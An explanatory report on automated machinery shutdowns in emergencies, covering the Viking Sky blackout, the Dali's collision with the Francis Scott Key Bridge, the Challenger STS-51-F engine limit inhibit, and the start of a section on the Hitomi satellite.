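### Could the crew have kept the engines running?

SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, generally calls for a warning and a chance to intervene before automation stops a ship's propulsion. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority does not say whether the crew could have blocked the low-oil shutdowns, but it does report that the engines were hard to restart. They kept shutting down while the oil pressure was low. Once the pressure returned, the engineers had to reset the alarm at the engine, start the engine there, and then do another reset in the control room before they could run it remotely. Several attempts failed because they did these steps in the wrong order.

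The crew had more success with the protection on the propulsion motors. When waves lifted the propellers out of the water, the motors could speed up and trip, meaning they shut off automatically. The chief engineer controlled them by hand to prevent this, while an electrician stood by to reset any trips at once. The protection stayed in place, but having the electrician ready kept each shutdown short.

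Overriding the oil protection would have been much riskier. MAN said that exposing the suction pipe to air even briefly could severely damage the engine. The investigators don't estimate how long an engine would have lasted. Since the pipes were exposed only during the larger movements, an engine might have run for some minutes on an interrupted oil supply, and a few minutes of thrust could save a ship about to hit the rocks.

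At 13:45, however, the ship needed power for hours rather than minutes, and its engineers did not yet know that the oil tanks were low. With an override, they might have kept all three engines running until the engines were wrecked. Instead, the engines shut down, and all three worked again once they had oil. Generator 2 stopped for low oil pressure once more that evening, and the engineers added oil and had it running again in about five minutes. The protection that caused the blackout may therefore also have made the recovery possible.

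An override would have helped most if the crew had understood the problem and needed only a short burst of power. They could have added oil in the two days before the blackout, which would have been much safer.

### Why the crew distrusted the oil alarms

A low-level alarm sounded for generator 2 at 01:11 on 22 March, and four sounded for generator 4 on the morning of the accident. Another sounded for generator 1 at 13:40, five minutes before the first shutdown. The engineers on watch acknowledged every alarm, and each cleared within about a minute. A level that dips and recovers in rough seas may mean that the suction pipe is nearly exposed, but it is easy to dismiss as a bad reading.

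The engineers had reason to doubt the automatic readings. On the morning of the accident, the remote system showed 1.9 cubic metres in generator 4's tank, while the hand measurement gave 3.0. The sensors were made for tanks up to 15 metres deep but were measuring about half a metre of oil. The system sent the measurement to a computer intended for planning the ship's stability, which corrected for tilt and rounded the result. For generator 1, that computer used a tank model with the wrong dimensions and always gave a figure 568 litres too low.

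Crew members and service technicians tried to fix the mismatch by changing the value entered for the sensor's height above the tank bottom. This made the two readings agree at the current oil level, but they diverged again when the level changed. Each time a fix seemed to work and then failed, the engineers had more reason to treat the alarms as false.

The engineers relied on hand measurements instead, which the investigators agree were more accurate, but had no minimum to compare them with. When the shipyard delivered the ship in 2017, generator 4's tank held about 6.2 cubic metres, twice as much as on the day of the accident. The last page of a six-page drawing gave the only minimums specific to the ship, 5.04 cubic metres for the small engines and 6.72 for the large ones. These were meant to maintain the quality of the oil, not to keep the pipe covered. In 2016, an engineer on a sister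 ship had asked MAN for the correct levels, and MAN had referred the engineer to the shipyard. The ships' management company knew of the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident.

The crew had also lowered the alarm thresholds, probably to reduce the number of alarms. Generator 1's low-level alarm was set at 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017 and below 2.3 by the day of the accident. Any engineer could change these settings without leaving a record. Cost was also a reason for keeping less oil in the tanks, since a fuller tank meant more oil to throw away if water got in.

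These pressures only partly excuse the low oil levels. The investigators noted that keeping enough oil in an engine is a basic task for any engineer, and they could not fully explain why nobody topped up the tanks before the storm.

### A thousand alarms in ten seconds

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms too large for operators to read and act on. About 1,000 alarms registered in Viking Sky's engine control room in the ten seconds after the blackout. Many may have been accurate, since a power failure stops a lot of equipment at once, but together they were little help in finding the cause.

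Engineers in the control room received about 50 alarms during the early morning watch and 150 during the next. All had equal priority, so an alarm for an open refrigerator door looked the same as one for an engine shutting down for lack of oil pressure. After the first two engines stopped at 13:45, the alarms giving the reason took about 8 seconds to appear, and some 50 others had registered by then.

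Other industries had already faced this problem. The investigators cite the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast.

The flood of alarms does not fully explain the slow diagnosis. The engine displays had shown low oil pressure since the first shutdowns, 27 minutes before anyone began pumping oil. The investigators suggested that the engineers, under stress, may have concentrated on restarting the engines instead of finding out why they had stopped. Nobody can check this properly because the control room had no sound recording.

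### A recovery nobody had practised

Viking Sky's automatic blackout recovery system worked by starting a standby generator, but none was available because generator 3 was broken and the other three were already in use. The crew had practised blackouts, but never one without a standby generator. The investigators do not explain why. Perhaps the drills followed the automatic procedure, which would normally have had a standby generator available. Bainbridge had warned that automation leaves operators with the cases it cannot handle, as happened to this crew.

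The engineers took 14 minutes to begin adding oil, another 10 to get generator 2 running and connected, and 15 more to get both propulsion motors working. Some of this time was unavoidable. The transfer pump could move 10 cubic metres an hour, enough to raise the oil in generator 2's tank by about 12 centimetres in ten minutes. To connect a second generator, they would also have to match its speed to that of the first, which kept changing as the waves altered the load on the propellers.

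Practice could have helped the engineers diagnose the problem faster and spend less time on failed restarts. Even after generator 2 was ready for automatic control, they left it in manual because they did not want to risk another blackout so close to shore.

### The dispute over redundancy

The Safe Return to Port rules require a large passenger ship to be able to get back to port after a fire or flood disables one engine room. Viking Sky needed 8,824 kilowatts to make 6 knots into a gale, and either engine room could normally supply 11,760. With generator 3 broken, the aft room could supply only 5,040. The investigators concluded that the ship should not have left Tromsø, and found that nobody had reported the broken generator to the flag state or to Lloyd's Register, the classification society that certified the ship.

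The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates Norwegian ships, rejected this reasoning on the day the report came out. It said the redundancy finding did not apply because the main problem was too little oil in all four tanks, so a blackout would probably have happened even with generator 3 working. The investigators accept this possibility but do not regard it as a reason to sail without the required reserve.

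A fourth engine short of oil would probably have added little protection, as the regulator says, but it might have served as the standby that the automatic recovery needed. Oil drains back into the tank when an engine stops, about 1.2 cubic metres for one of the larger engines, so generator 3 could have started with a fuller tank than the others. The oil level would have dropped again once it was running, so it might have helped only briefly. Either way, the ship had left port without enough power to cope with a fire in its forward engine room.

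The two agencies also disagree about the tanks. SOLAS requires essential machinery to work while the ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees, far more than Viking Sky did at the first shutdown. The shipyard, Lloyd's Register and SINTEF Ocean each ran simulations in which the suction pipe was exposed to air within those limits. The exposure lasted about one second in the shipyard's simulation and up to five seconds in Lloyd's Register's. Lloyd's Register considered this negligible, but the investigators considered any exposure a breach.

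The regulator maintains that the design complies, and points out that the ships have had no drop in oil pressure since they began carrying more oil. That is good evidence that fuller tanks work in the conditions the ships have met, but weaker evidence that they would work at the extreme angles in the rule.

### What happened to the recommendations

The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) makes 14 safety recommendations: five to the Norwegian Maritime Authority, four to the ship's managers, three to Lloyd's Register and two to Fincantieri, the shipyard. Several depend on the finding, which the regulator does not accept, that the tanks did not comply with the rules.

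By then, the ship's managers had already set minimum oil levels, begun logging changes to alarm settings, and added a separate screen that shows only alarms related to a blackout. Crews now practise a full recovery without a standby generator at least twice a year. If a large generator is out of service, the ship may sail only in winds up to force 6, well below the winds forecast for Hustadvika.

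The investigators welcomed the higher oil levels but noted that nobody had calculated how far the ship could safely tilt at those levels. They asked the managers to work out those limits, and asked both the shipyard and the managers to provide more reliable level sensors.

The recommendation on alarms has led to work on an international standard. Because of the Viking Sky accident, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, agreed to develop standards for managing alarms in engine control rooms, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026). The sub-committee approved a draft outline in January 2026 and aims to finish by 2028. At the same meeting, it completed draft guidance on Safe Return to Port that covers the operation of ships as well as their construction.

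Ships' bridges already have an alarm standard, but IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers, argued against copying it for engineers. Bridge officers are always on watch and mainly need fewer distractions, whereas engineers may be away from the control room and have to trace a fault through connected machinery. IMarEST attributed alarm floods to poor design and configuration, not operators' shortcomings, and called for better rules on which alarms to suppress.

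## Dali: automatic shutdown and manual recovery before the Baltimore bridge collapse

Five years after Viking Sky's blackout, automation stopped another ship's engine to protect the engine while the ship was close to danger. The container ship Dali was leaving Baltimore early on 26 March 2024 when its lights went out about 0.6 miles from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Its only main engine stopped eight seconds later. About four minutes after that, the ship hit one of the bridge's piers, and much of the bridge fell into the river. Six of the seven men who had been repairing potholes on the bridge died.

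The engine's safety system shut the engine down too quickly for the crew to prevent it. Restoring electrical power took too long because the crew had left some circuit breakers in manual mode instead of letting them switch over automatically, and were using a fuel pump that could not restart itself.

### The loose wire

NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives the full account of the accident. Dali's generators fed a high-voltage switchboard at 6,600 volts. A transformer reduced the voltage for a low-voltage switchboard, which supplied the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling-water pumps. The ship had two transformers for this and needed only one at a time. Circuit breakers on either side connected each transformer to the switchboards.

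The high-voltage breaker for transformer 1 stayed closed only as long as it received a small control voltage, and one of the wires carrying that voltage was loose. When HD Hyundai Heavy Industries (HHI) built the ship, the printed label on this wire was left too close to the tip, which made the wire too thick to go fully into its terminal. The tip rested against the clamp instead of inside it, and carried current until vibration or some other movement broke the contact.

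When contact broke, the breaker opened just as it would have if an engineer had turned its switch. The ship's monitoring system detected nothing abnormal, so it gave no warning.

The loose wire had caused no trouble for months because the crew had been using transformer 2. On 25 March, while restoring power after a blackout in port, the electrician switched to transformer 1, which was common practice. After the accident, investigators left the ship's electrical system in the same arrangement. The ship blacked out after two days and again a few days later, and the investigators eventually traced the fault to the wire.

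### Four minutes to the pier

At the first blackout, Dali's bow was about 3,200 feet from the pier and the ship was moving at 8.9 knots, or about 15 feet per second. At that speed, it would have reached the pier in 213 seconds. Without its engine, it slowed to 6.4 knots and took 249 seconds.

| Time left | Event or action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4:09 | first blackout | no steering, no cooling water for the engine |
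| 4:01 | main engine stops | it never restarts |
| 3:42 | captain tells a crew member to stand by the anchor brake | anchor still secured |
| 3:11 | electrician closes the breakers by hand | low-voltage power and two steering pumps return |
| 3:10 | pilot phones for the bridge to be closed | police receive the order about two minutes later |
| 2:57 | pilot orders 20 degrees of left rudder | little effect without the engine |
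| 2:31 | pilot calls for a tug | nearest one to answer is 16 minutes away |
| 2:07 | pilot orders the left anchor dropped | brake will not open at first |
| 2:05 | second blackout | one steering pump keeps working on emergency power |
| 1:46 | pilot orders full left rudder | rudder takes 31 seconds to get there |
| 1:33 | electrician switches to transformer 2 by hand | low-voltage power returns |
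| 1:23 | pilot orders the bow thruster to push left | thruster has no working pumps |
| 1:13 | engineer restarts the fuel pump by hand | fuel pressure returns to normal |
| 0:59 | bow leaves the channel | ship begins to ground in mud |
| 0:48 | police stop all traffic | no moving vehicles on the bridge at impact |
| 0:10 | anchor chain starts running out | too late to matter |

The crew had less than four minutes to respond effectively, because a ship displacing 112,000 tonnes cannot change course at the last moment. The NTSB found that the anchor would probably not have helped even if the crew had dropped it as soon as the pilot gave the order. The bow thruster, a sideways propeller near the front of the ship, does not work well above 5 knots, and Dali was still moving at 7.5. That left the rudder, which at low speed is fully effective only when the propeller pushes water past it.

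Dali was nearly on course when the power failed. It was passing the mouth of a side channel on its right, where deeper water made the pressure on the hull uneven and drew the bow to the right. In the first minute without steering, the ship's rate of turn rose from 0.7 to 4.5 degrees per minute. The pier stood 200 feet outside the channel.

The people in the wheelhouse also had to work out which systems had failed. When the pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, the second mate and the helmsman both said yes, although none of the steering pumps had power.

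The pilot's phone call did not depend on the ship's machinery, and it probably saved lives. Police were already at both ends of the bridge because of the roadworks. Nobody warned the road crew, who were on a break in their vehicles. The NTSB thought the crew might have had time to drive to a section that did not collapse if someone had warned them when the police got their orders.

### Six seconds to save the engine's thrust

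Dali's crew could not override an automatic engine shutdown for overspeed or low oil pressure. They could cancel a shutdown for low cooling-water pressure by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm, but only at the station controlling the engine, which was the wheelhouse that night. Cancelling it would have kept the engine running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, roughly its "slow ahead" speed at the time.

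The cooling pumps lost power at the first blackout, and the engine stopped eight seconds later. In that time, somebody in a dark wheelhouse would have had to pick out one alarm among many, realise that it meant the engine was about to stop, and find the button. The NTSB said it was unrealistic to expect this. HHI said it had intended the button for false alarms and sensor errors.

The shutdown was left over from an earlier plan for the ship. The first owner had asked for an engine that met the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required the shutdown. By the time HHI delivered Dali in 2015, the owner had instead chosen the American Bureau of Shipping, which did not require the shutdown but allowed it if the crew could override it. HHI therefore kept the shutdown and made it cancellable. The engine's designer, now called Everllence, told investigators that it had not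 "specified or encouraged" this shutdown.

The case for protecting the engine was therefore weaker than on Viking Sky, where running without oil could have quickly wrecked the engines. On Dali, HHI had already accepted that the engine could run slowly for a time after a low-pressure alarm. The NTSB concluded that the shutdown met classification standards but "endangered the vessel", because it took away propulsion when the ship needed it to manoeuvre.

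### Why the power came back slowly

The breakers on the high-voltage side of the transformers had an automatic and a manual mode. In automatic, if one transformer went offline, the other would take over after about 10 seconds. Both breakers were in manual, so the electrician had to find the problem in near darkness and close a breaker himself. He did this in 58 seconds, which the NTSB considered timely. Neither the shipbuilder, the classification society nor Synergy Marine, which managed and crewed the ship, had told crews which mode to use.

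The automatic mode seems to have worked. The Maritime Executive's *Loose Cable Found During NTSB Dali Investigation Could Cause Blackouts* describes a test after the accident in which engineers disconnected the wire. This blacked out the low-voltage equipment, and the system recovered through an automatic transfer.

The flushing pump caused the second blackout. Dali had pairs of fuel pumps for its generators that restarted automatically when power returned. For at least seven months, however, the crew had supplied generators 3 and 4 with the flushing pump, a single pump meant for clearing old fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. After a blackout, someone had to go down two decks with a torch to restart it.

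The crew did this because changes to the fuel system in 2020 had left old fuel in the proper pumps and pipes, and they feared it was contaminated. The previous chief engineer estimated that cleaning the pumps and pipes would take a few days, and said his workload left him no time.

After the first blackout, the generators kept running on the remaining fuel pressure. About two minutes later they slowed down, and the power management system disconnected them. The system had already begun starting generator 2, which was supplying the high-voltage switchboard within three seconds. But the transformer breakers had opened again, and the low-voltage side had no power until the electrician switched to transformer 2.

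The Dali had lost power in a similar way in port the day before. A crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake, which stalled the only generator in use. Generator 3 took over, ran for about five minutes without its fuel pump, and then failed too. The crew fixed both problems and sailed that night, still using the flushing pump. The NTSB found that these blackouts had not affected the ship's fitness to sail, but they had shown that a brief loss of power could lead to another one minutes later.

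The emergency generator also took too long to supply power, needing 70 seconds when international rules allowed 45. It could not start until a switch detected that the damper controlling air to its radiator was open, and the switch probably did not register this in time. Waiting for the damper helps keep the generator from overheating, but a jammed damper or a faulty switch can then delay emergency power for the whole ship. The NTSB suggested a design that opens the damper and starts the engine at the same time, with an alarm if the damper sticks.

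### How much time automatic switching would have saved

The NTSB found that automatic breakers would have cut the first blackout from 58 seconds to 10. They would not have prevented either blackout, nor would they have kept the engine running, because it stopped after 8 seconds and the automatic transfer took about 10.

The cooling pumps added a further delay. They restarted 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, so that the ship's equipment would not all start at once, and the crew could not restart the engine before then. The NTSB's timings can be combined to estimate what different settings would have gained, assuming that the second blackout, if it happened, came at the same moment:

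| Settings | Steering returns after | Main engine |
|---|---|---|
| As on the night | 58 s | restart possible from 1:43 until the second blackout at 2:04 |
| Automatic breakers | 10 s | restart possible from 0:55 until 2:04 |
| Proper fuel pumps | 58 s | restart possible from 1:43, no second blackout |
| Automatic breakers and proper fuel pumps | 10 s | restart possible from 0:55, no second blackout |
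| No cooling-water shutdown | 58 s | keeps running until 2:04 |
| All three changes | 10 s | keeps running throughout |

The crew had at most 21 seconds to restart the engine before the second blackout. After that blackout, the cooling pumps would have been ready again with 48 seconds remaining, when the bow was already out of the channel.

Automatic breakers would have restored steering while the ship was still heading almost straight, when a small correction might have been enough. But the rudder is weak at that speed with the engine stopped. Removing the cooling-water shutdown would have kept the propeller turning, but the crew could not have moved the rudder for the first 58 seconds. Both changes together would have given the crew steering and propulsion at the same time for nearly two minutes, even with the wrong fuel pump.

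The NTSB said only that the engine would have been available for manoeuvring and that the crew would have had more time, and these figures do not prove that the ship would have missed the pier.

The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the collision to a loose wire and the resulting loss of power, and said the ship's closeness to the bridge limited the time for recovery. It described the cooling-water shutdown, the flushing pump, the manual breakers and the emergency generator's damper as safety concerns that did not cause the first blackout, but it called the crew's use of the flushing pump "inappropriate" and Synergy's oversight inadequate.

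### What SOLAS requires before a shutdown

Regulation 31 in Chapter II-1 of SOLAS covers machinery controls. For ships built since July 2004 with engine controls in the wheelhouse, it requires automation to warn the officer of the watch before slowing or stopping the propulsion. The warning must come early enough for the officer to assess the ship's situation in an emergency, and the officer must have a chance to intervene manually.

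The rule makes an exception where intervening would destroy the engine or other propulsion equipment within a short time. Its example is overspeed, in which an engine may break apart before anyone can weigh the risks. A similar argument could apply to a complete loss of oil pressure.

The rule applied to Dali because the ship was built about a decade after the rule took effect, traded internationally and had engine controls in the wheelhouse. Its overspeed shutdown fits the exception. The cooling-water shutdown fits less clearly because the cancel button let the engine keep running. The officer should therefore have had a warning and a real chance to intervene.

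On paper, Dali's alarm and button met the SOLAS requirements. An officer can hardly assess the ship's position and the risks it faces in six seconds, especially during a blackout, though a builder could argue that six seconds of warning was enough because SOLAS sets no minimum. The NTSB found that the shutdown met classification standards, but that finding does not settle whether the officer had the time that SOLAS calls for.

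This kind of warning works best when a fault develops gradually. If a cooling pump wears out, the pressure may fall for minutes before it becomes critical. In a blackout the pump stops at once, so only delaying or omitting the shutdown would give the officer more time.

### The shipbuilder and the operator

HHI blames the owner and operator for how they ran the ship. In a statement quoted in Waterways Journal's *NTSB Posts Final Dali Findings*, it said that if the transformers had been in automatic mode and the proper fuel pumps had been in use, power would have returned "within seconds" and the second blackout would not have happened. It also argued that regular maintenance should have found the loose wire.

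HHI is largely right about the electrical power. But it says the second blackout led to the tragedy, and by then the main engine had been off for almost two minutes because of a shutdown that HHI had configured. HHI also says the crew switched to transformer 2 after the first blackout, whereas the NTSB found that the electrician reconnected transformer 1 and switched to transformer 2 only after the second.

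Its argument about maintenance is weaker. The NTSB noted that the ship had thousands of terminals, that HHI had recommended checking connections but hadn't said how, and that handling so many delicate wires could cause faults. The agency thought a thermal camera, which shows poor connections as warm spots, might have found the wire.

Synergy says the loose wire had nothing to do with its operation of the ship. According to Insurance Journal's *Shipbuilder, Baltimore Officials Seize Upon Criminal Charges Against Dali Manager* (2026), the company calls the flushing pump "wholly irrelevant to the cause of the allision" (a collision with a fixed object). The first blackout would have happened with any fuel pump, but the flushing pump caused the second, which cut short the crew's only realistic chance of restarting the engine.

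In May 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two Synergy companies and a technical superintendent. It alleges that with the proper fuel pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge. The NTSB said only that the second blackout would probably not have happened with those pumps. Even without that blackout, the ship would still have had to restart its engine and turn in the two and a half minutes that remained.

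Prosecutors also allege that the superintendent falsely told investigators he had not known about the flushing pump. The NTSB reported that Synergy's managers were unaware of the practice, but it also cited a January 2024 email, copied to the ship's technical manager, in which the previous chief engineer wrote that the proper pumps were out of use. Synergy denies the charges and accused the department of "criminalizing a tragic accident" in a statement quoted by The Maritime Executive. In June, Dali's chief engineer admitted committing a federal safety violation by hiding a hazard before the power loss, according to *Key Bridge collapse probe* (Soisson, 2026).

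Synergy and the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, have also sued HHI, claiming that it designed the switchboard defectively. A US court dismissed the case in August 2026 without ruling on that claim because it found that another place would be more suitable for hearing the case, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*.

### Recommendations and responses

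Several of the NTSB's recommendations of November 2025 concern shutdowns and recovery:

- **Synergy** should make sure that low cooling-water pressure does not automatically stop this model of engine on any of its ships. It should also have crews keep the transformer breakers in automatic except during maintenance, use the proper fuel pumps, and check wiring with thermal cameras.
- **HHI** should find the ships it built with this engine and shutdown, and alert their owners. It should also keep wire labels from blocking terminals.
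- **ClassNK**, Dali's classification society at the time of the accident, should pass on the lessons about wiring and emergency generators to the other main societies.
- **The US Coast Guard** should study backup systems that would keep large single-engine cargo ships moving and steering in restricted waters.

The engine recommendation should be fairly easy to carry out, since engineers can change the shutdown settings at any time. But HHI declined to consider reconfiguring the engines and argued for training crews to use the emergency procedure instead, according to TTNews' *NTSB Finds 2 Blackouts Disabled Ship That Hit Key Bridge* (2025). The NTSB had already concluded that the procedure would not have helped in an emergency like this one. Training might help an officer find the button faster, but the procedure would still have to work within six seconds of an alarm that may never have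 sounded on that officer's watch before.

By then, Synergy had introduced a policy of switching transformers twice a year, which makes a fault in the unused one less likely to go unnoticed. One of its technical managers had also told the crews he oversaw to stop relying on flushing pumps, but the company had not made this a formal policy. At the board meeting, Homendy complained that it had had 20 months to do so. Since then, neither company appears to have announced that it has adopted the NTSB's recommendations on shutdowns and recovery.

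The Coast Guard published a broad review of the risks to US ports in September 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*). The review found that ports across the country remain vulnerable to a disaster like the Baltimore bridge collapse, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* (2026).

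## Space Shuttle Challenger, 1985: controllers block a second engine shutdown

An officer on Dali had six seconds to cancel an engine shutdown. On 29 July 1985, flight controllers in Houston had about half a minute. The Space Shuttle Challenger was climbing towards orbit on mission STS-51-F, with seven people on board, when failing temperature sensors led a computer to stop one of its three main engines. Similar readings then appeared on a second engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, recommended turning off the automatic shutdowns, and Challenger reached orbit on its two remaining engines. (The accident that destroyed Challenger six months later began in a booster rocket and had nothing to do with these sensors.)

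### Redline limits and the switch

In each main engine, a turbopump delivered liquid hydrogen at high pressure. Hot gas drove the pump's turbine, and if the gas got too hot, the engine could explode. Each engine therefore had a computer that shut it down when the gas leaving the turbine passed a set temperature, called a redline limit.

Two sensors on each engine measured this temperature, according to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in its Houston space centre's newsletter. Each sensor was a thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rose with temperature. The computer took a reading once a second and would stop the engine only after three in a row above the redline, so a shutdown could come about two seconds after the first high reading.

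The sensor wires had to survive extreme heat and sometimes broke, so the computer ignored any reading too extreme to be real, which on this flight included anything above about 1,340 °C. If a damaged sensor gave a false reading between the redline and that cut-off, the computer took it to mean that the pump was overheating. When the computer ignored a broken sensor, whether the engine kept running depended on the other sensor alone.

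Stopping an engine on the launch pad has minor consequences. On 12 July, according to NASA, a coolant valve on one of Challenger's engines closed too slowly, and all three engines shut down three seconds before the planned lift-off. The launch slipped by 17 days. In flight, the consequences depend on the Shuttle's speed and height and on how many other engines are running.

The designers allowed for this with a three-position switch in the cockpit. "Enable" kept the redline shutdowns on, and "inhibit" turned them off. "Auto", the normal setting, kept them on until one engine stopped, then turned them off for the other two. The protection on Viking Sky's engines did not account for how many were still running.

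### The climb to orbit

The times below come from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), the newsletter, and extracts from an Aviation Week article posted online in Crawford's *Abort to Orbit* (1985). These sources differ by up to ten seconds on some events.

| Minutes and seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | sensor A on the centre engine begins to drift |
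| 3:41 | sensor B on the centre engine fails |
| 5:43 | sensor A passes the redline and the centre engine stops; "auto" turns off the limits for the other two |
| 5:55 | commander Gordon Fullerton selects "abort to orbit" |
| 7:00 | controllers have the limits turned back on |
| 8:13 | sensor B on the right engine passes the redline |
| 8:16 | that sensor's reading becomes too extreme to be real |
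| 8:45 | controllers have the limits turned off again |
| 9:42 | the two remaining engines shut down as planned |

The first shutdown was a false activation, since everything else about the centre engine appeared normal. Brian Perry, who was tracking Challenger's path, worked out within seconds that it could still reach orbit on two engines, though a lower orbit than planned. The crew burned off about 4,100 pounds of manoeuvring fuel to lighten the Shuttle.

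At seven minutes, Challenger could now reach a runway in Europe on one engine. A second shutdown would no longer put it in the sea, so Howard asked for the limits to be turned back on. She said her team did not want them off unless really necessary, and that working out which position the switch should be in was one of its most important jobs.

Just over a minute later, Challenger passed the point at which it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Sensor B on the right engine then failed. Three of the six sensors had now failed, and the right engine's other sensor read close to the redline. "Flight, limits to inhibit," Howard called. Cleon Lacefield, the flight director, passed this to the astronaut Dick Richards, who radioed the crew, and Fullerton moved the switch.

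NASA's *SSME Overview* (2003) gives the usual burn time as 520 seconds, and the two remaining engines had to burn for about a minute longer. Challenger was still 110 feet per second short of its target speed, and the crew made up the difference with the smaller manoeuvring engines. The first orbit was about 265 by 200 kilometres, and three more burns raised it to roughly 315 kilometres. Because of the lost height and fuel, one experiment got only four of its eight planned engine burns, but the crew completed most of the scientific programme and stayed in orbit for an extra day.

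### What a second shutdown would have meant

According to the newsletter, Challenger had to go to orbit at that moment and needed both engines to get there. But after re-examining the data, Lacefield said that Challenger could still have reached "a safe but tenuous orbit" if the right engine had stopped while its sensors were malfunctioning, according to the extracts in Crawford.

The larger danger may have been to people on the ground. The external tank weighed 39 tons, and a second shutdown would have dropped it on a populated part of Europe, somewhere along a line running through central France and Switzerland towards Athens. It actually fell in the ocean south of Australia.

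It is also doubtful that the engine was about to stop. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, praised Howard's decision but cautioned in the NASA newsletter that it might be wrong to say she "saved the Shuttle", because nobody could easily know whether the last sensor would have shut the engine down. The mission report records that sensor A on the right engine stayed within its limits, so the computer would probably have kept the engine running even with the switch at "enable". Howard's decision was still a good precaution.

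### Why the controllers had time

If both sensors on the right engine had read above the redline at the same time, nobody could have intervened in time. The computer would have shut the engine down in about two seconds, whereas 32 seconds passed between the first high reading and the radio call. The engines could not be restarted in flight, so nobody could have reversed the shutdown.

The controllers had more time to respond because the sensors failed one at a time. While sensor A still read below the redline, the engine kept running, and Howard could see that it was one bad reading away from a shutdown. She was watching the temperatures themselves and had just seen the centre engine go through the same sequence. With only a general engine warning, she would first have had to find out which sensors had failed.

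She also had more information than the engine's computer, which monitored only that engine. She could see the readings from all three engines and hear from Perry's team how far the Shuttle had got. Challenger's need for thrust changed twice in three minutes, and each time the controllers moved the switch to match.

Practice also helped the Challenger team, whereas Viking Sky's crew had never practised the blackout they faced. Three days before the launch, the same Challenger team had rehearsed an abort to orbit with the centre engine out, and Perry said the real one "seemed real familiar." The newsletter does not mention the rehearsal including failing sensors on a second engine, so Howard may have had to work out that part as it happened.

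The team had even longer to act before the first shutdown, when the centre engine relied on a single drifting sensor for about two minutes, but they left the limits on. With three engines running, Challenger could lose one safely, so leaving the limits on was probably the better choice even though the alarm turned out to be false.

### Could the pump really have been too hot?

With the limits off, an engine that really was overheating would have kept running. Whether that risk was worth taking depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the next reading over the redline is genuine, *S* the harm from a second shutdown, and *E* the harm from an exploding engine. With the limits on, such a reading costs *S* whether it is true or false. With them off, it costs *E*, but only if it is true. Turning the limits off is therefore the better choice when

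*q* × *E* < *S*.

This assumes that every real overheating would cause an explosion, which overstates the danger. If a second shutdown would be nearly as bad as an explosion, the controllers should turn the limits off even when the overheating is quite likely to be real. If it would be only a tenth as bad, they need to be at least 90 per cent sure that the sensors are wrong. This explains why Howard wanted the limits on at seven minutes, when Challenger could land on one engine, and off at 8:45. If Lacefield was right in his later view that the crew could have reached orbit anyway, the controllers needed better evidence about the sensors than they may have thought at the time.

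The controllers had quite good evidence that the sensors were at fault. Howard said that the other engine readings looked good when the right engine's sensor failed. The newsletter describes two readings that would have revealed a hot pump on the centre engine. An oxidiser valve would have moved to give the pump more power, but it did not move, and the discharge pressures were normal. Flight controllers could see both readings during the climb, and neither depended on the temperature sensors. Those sensors had also failed on earlier flights.

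The temperatures alone were more ambiguous. High readings in two engines on one flight might suggest a bad type of sensor, but one real fault can also heat several engines. NASA's *Booster Standard Console Procedures* (2005), the manual for Howard's successors, describes how low pressure in the hydrogen supply can push the turbine temperatures towards their redlines and stop engines one after another, and requires the limits to stay on in that case. Under the manual, controllers also treat an engine as suspect if all its working sensors for a given measurement are drifting towards the limit. The right engine's last working temperature sensor was reading close to the redline, so the case for blaming the sensors rested mainly on the valves and pressures.

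The crew could still have stopped an overheating engine with a push-button. The newsletter calls the decision a gamble that a trained person could judge the data as fast as a computer. That seems optimistic, because even if Howard had recognised real overheating at once, her warning would have had to pass through two people to reach the crew. For the 57 seconds until the engines shut down as planned, Challenger's safety depended much more on Howard being right about the sensors than on how fast anyone could react.

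### New sensors and a written rule

A week after the launch, Aviation Week (1985) reported that the incident would intensify reviews of the Shuttle's engine procedures. NASA had already decided to develop a new temperature sensor because of the earlier failures and planned to use it from the next mission, due on 24 August. NASA said it would not launch again until it fully understood the shutdown.

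By 2005 each fuel pump had four of these temperature sensors, and the computer shut down the engine only if every working sensor read above its limit. The gas temperature varied around the turbine exhaust, so engineers could set different limits for the two pairs of sensors. The extra sensors would still be little help if the same heat damaged them all.

The NASA manual also has a rule that closely fits Howard's decision. If one engine has stopped, several sensors of the same type have failed, and a remaining engine is one sensor failure away from a false shutdown, controllers should have the limits turned off. It is unclear how much of this rule existed in 1985. The manual describes the choice as balancing the risk of catastrophic engine failure against the risk of an abort with two engines out, and tells controllers to turn the limits back on as soon as the flight allows.

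NASA was stricter about using vibration data, which can also reveal a failing pump. The Shuttle programme never let the engines' older vibration sensors trigger a shutdown because nobody could reliably tell a broken sensor from a broken pump. NASA developed a replacement for that reason, but the manual did not allow controllers to use its data, even to call an engine suspect, until the programme had approved it for shutdowns.

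## Hitomi: a satellite whose safe mode made it spin faster

On 26 March 2016, controllers of the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi had nearly six hours to intervene, but nobody was watching. Hitomi's software had wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating, and its correction slowly turned the satellite away from the Sun. Hours later, Hitomi switched to safe mode, a reduced state meant to protect a spacecraft until controllers can help. The thrusters then spun it faster and faster until parts of it broke off.

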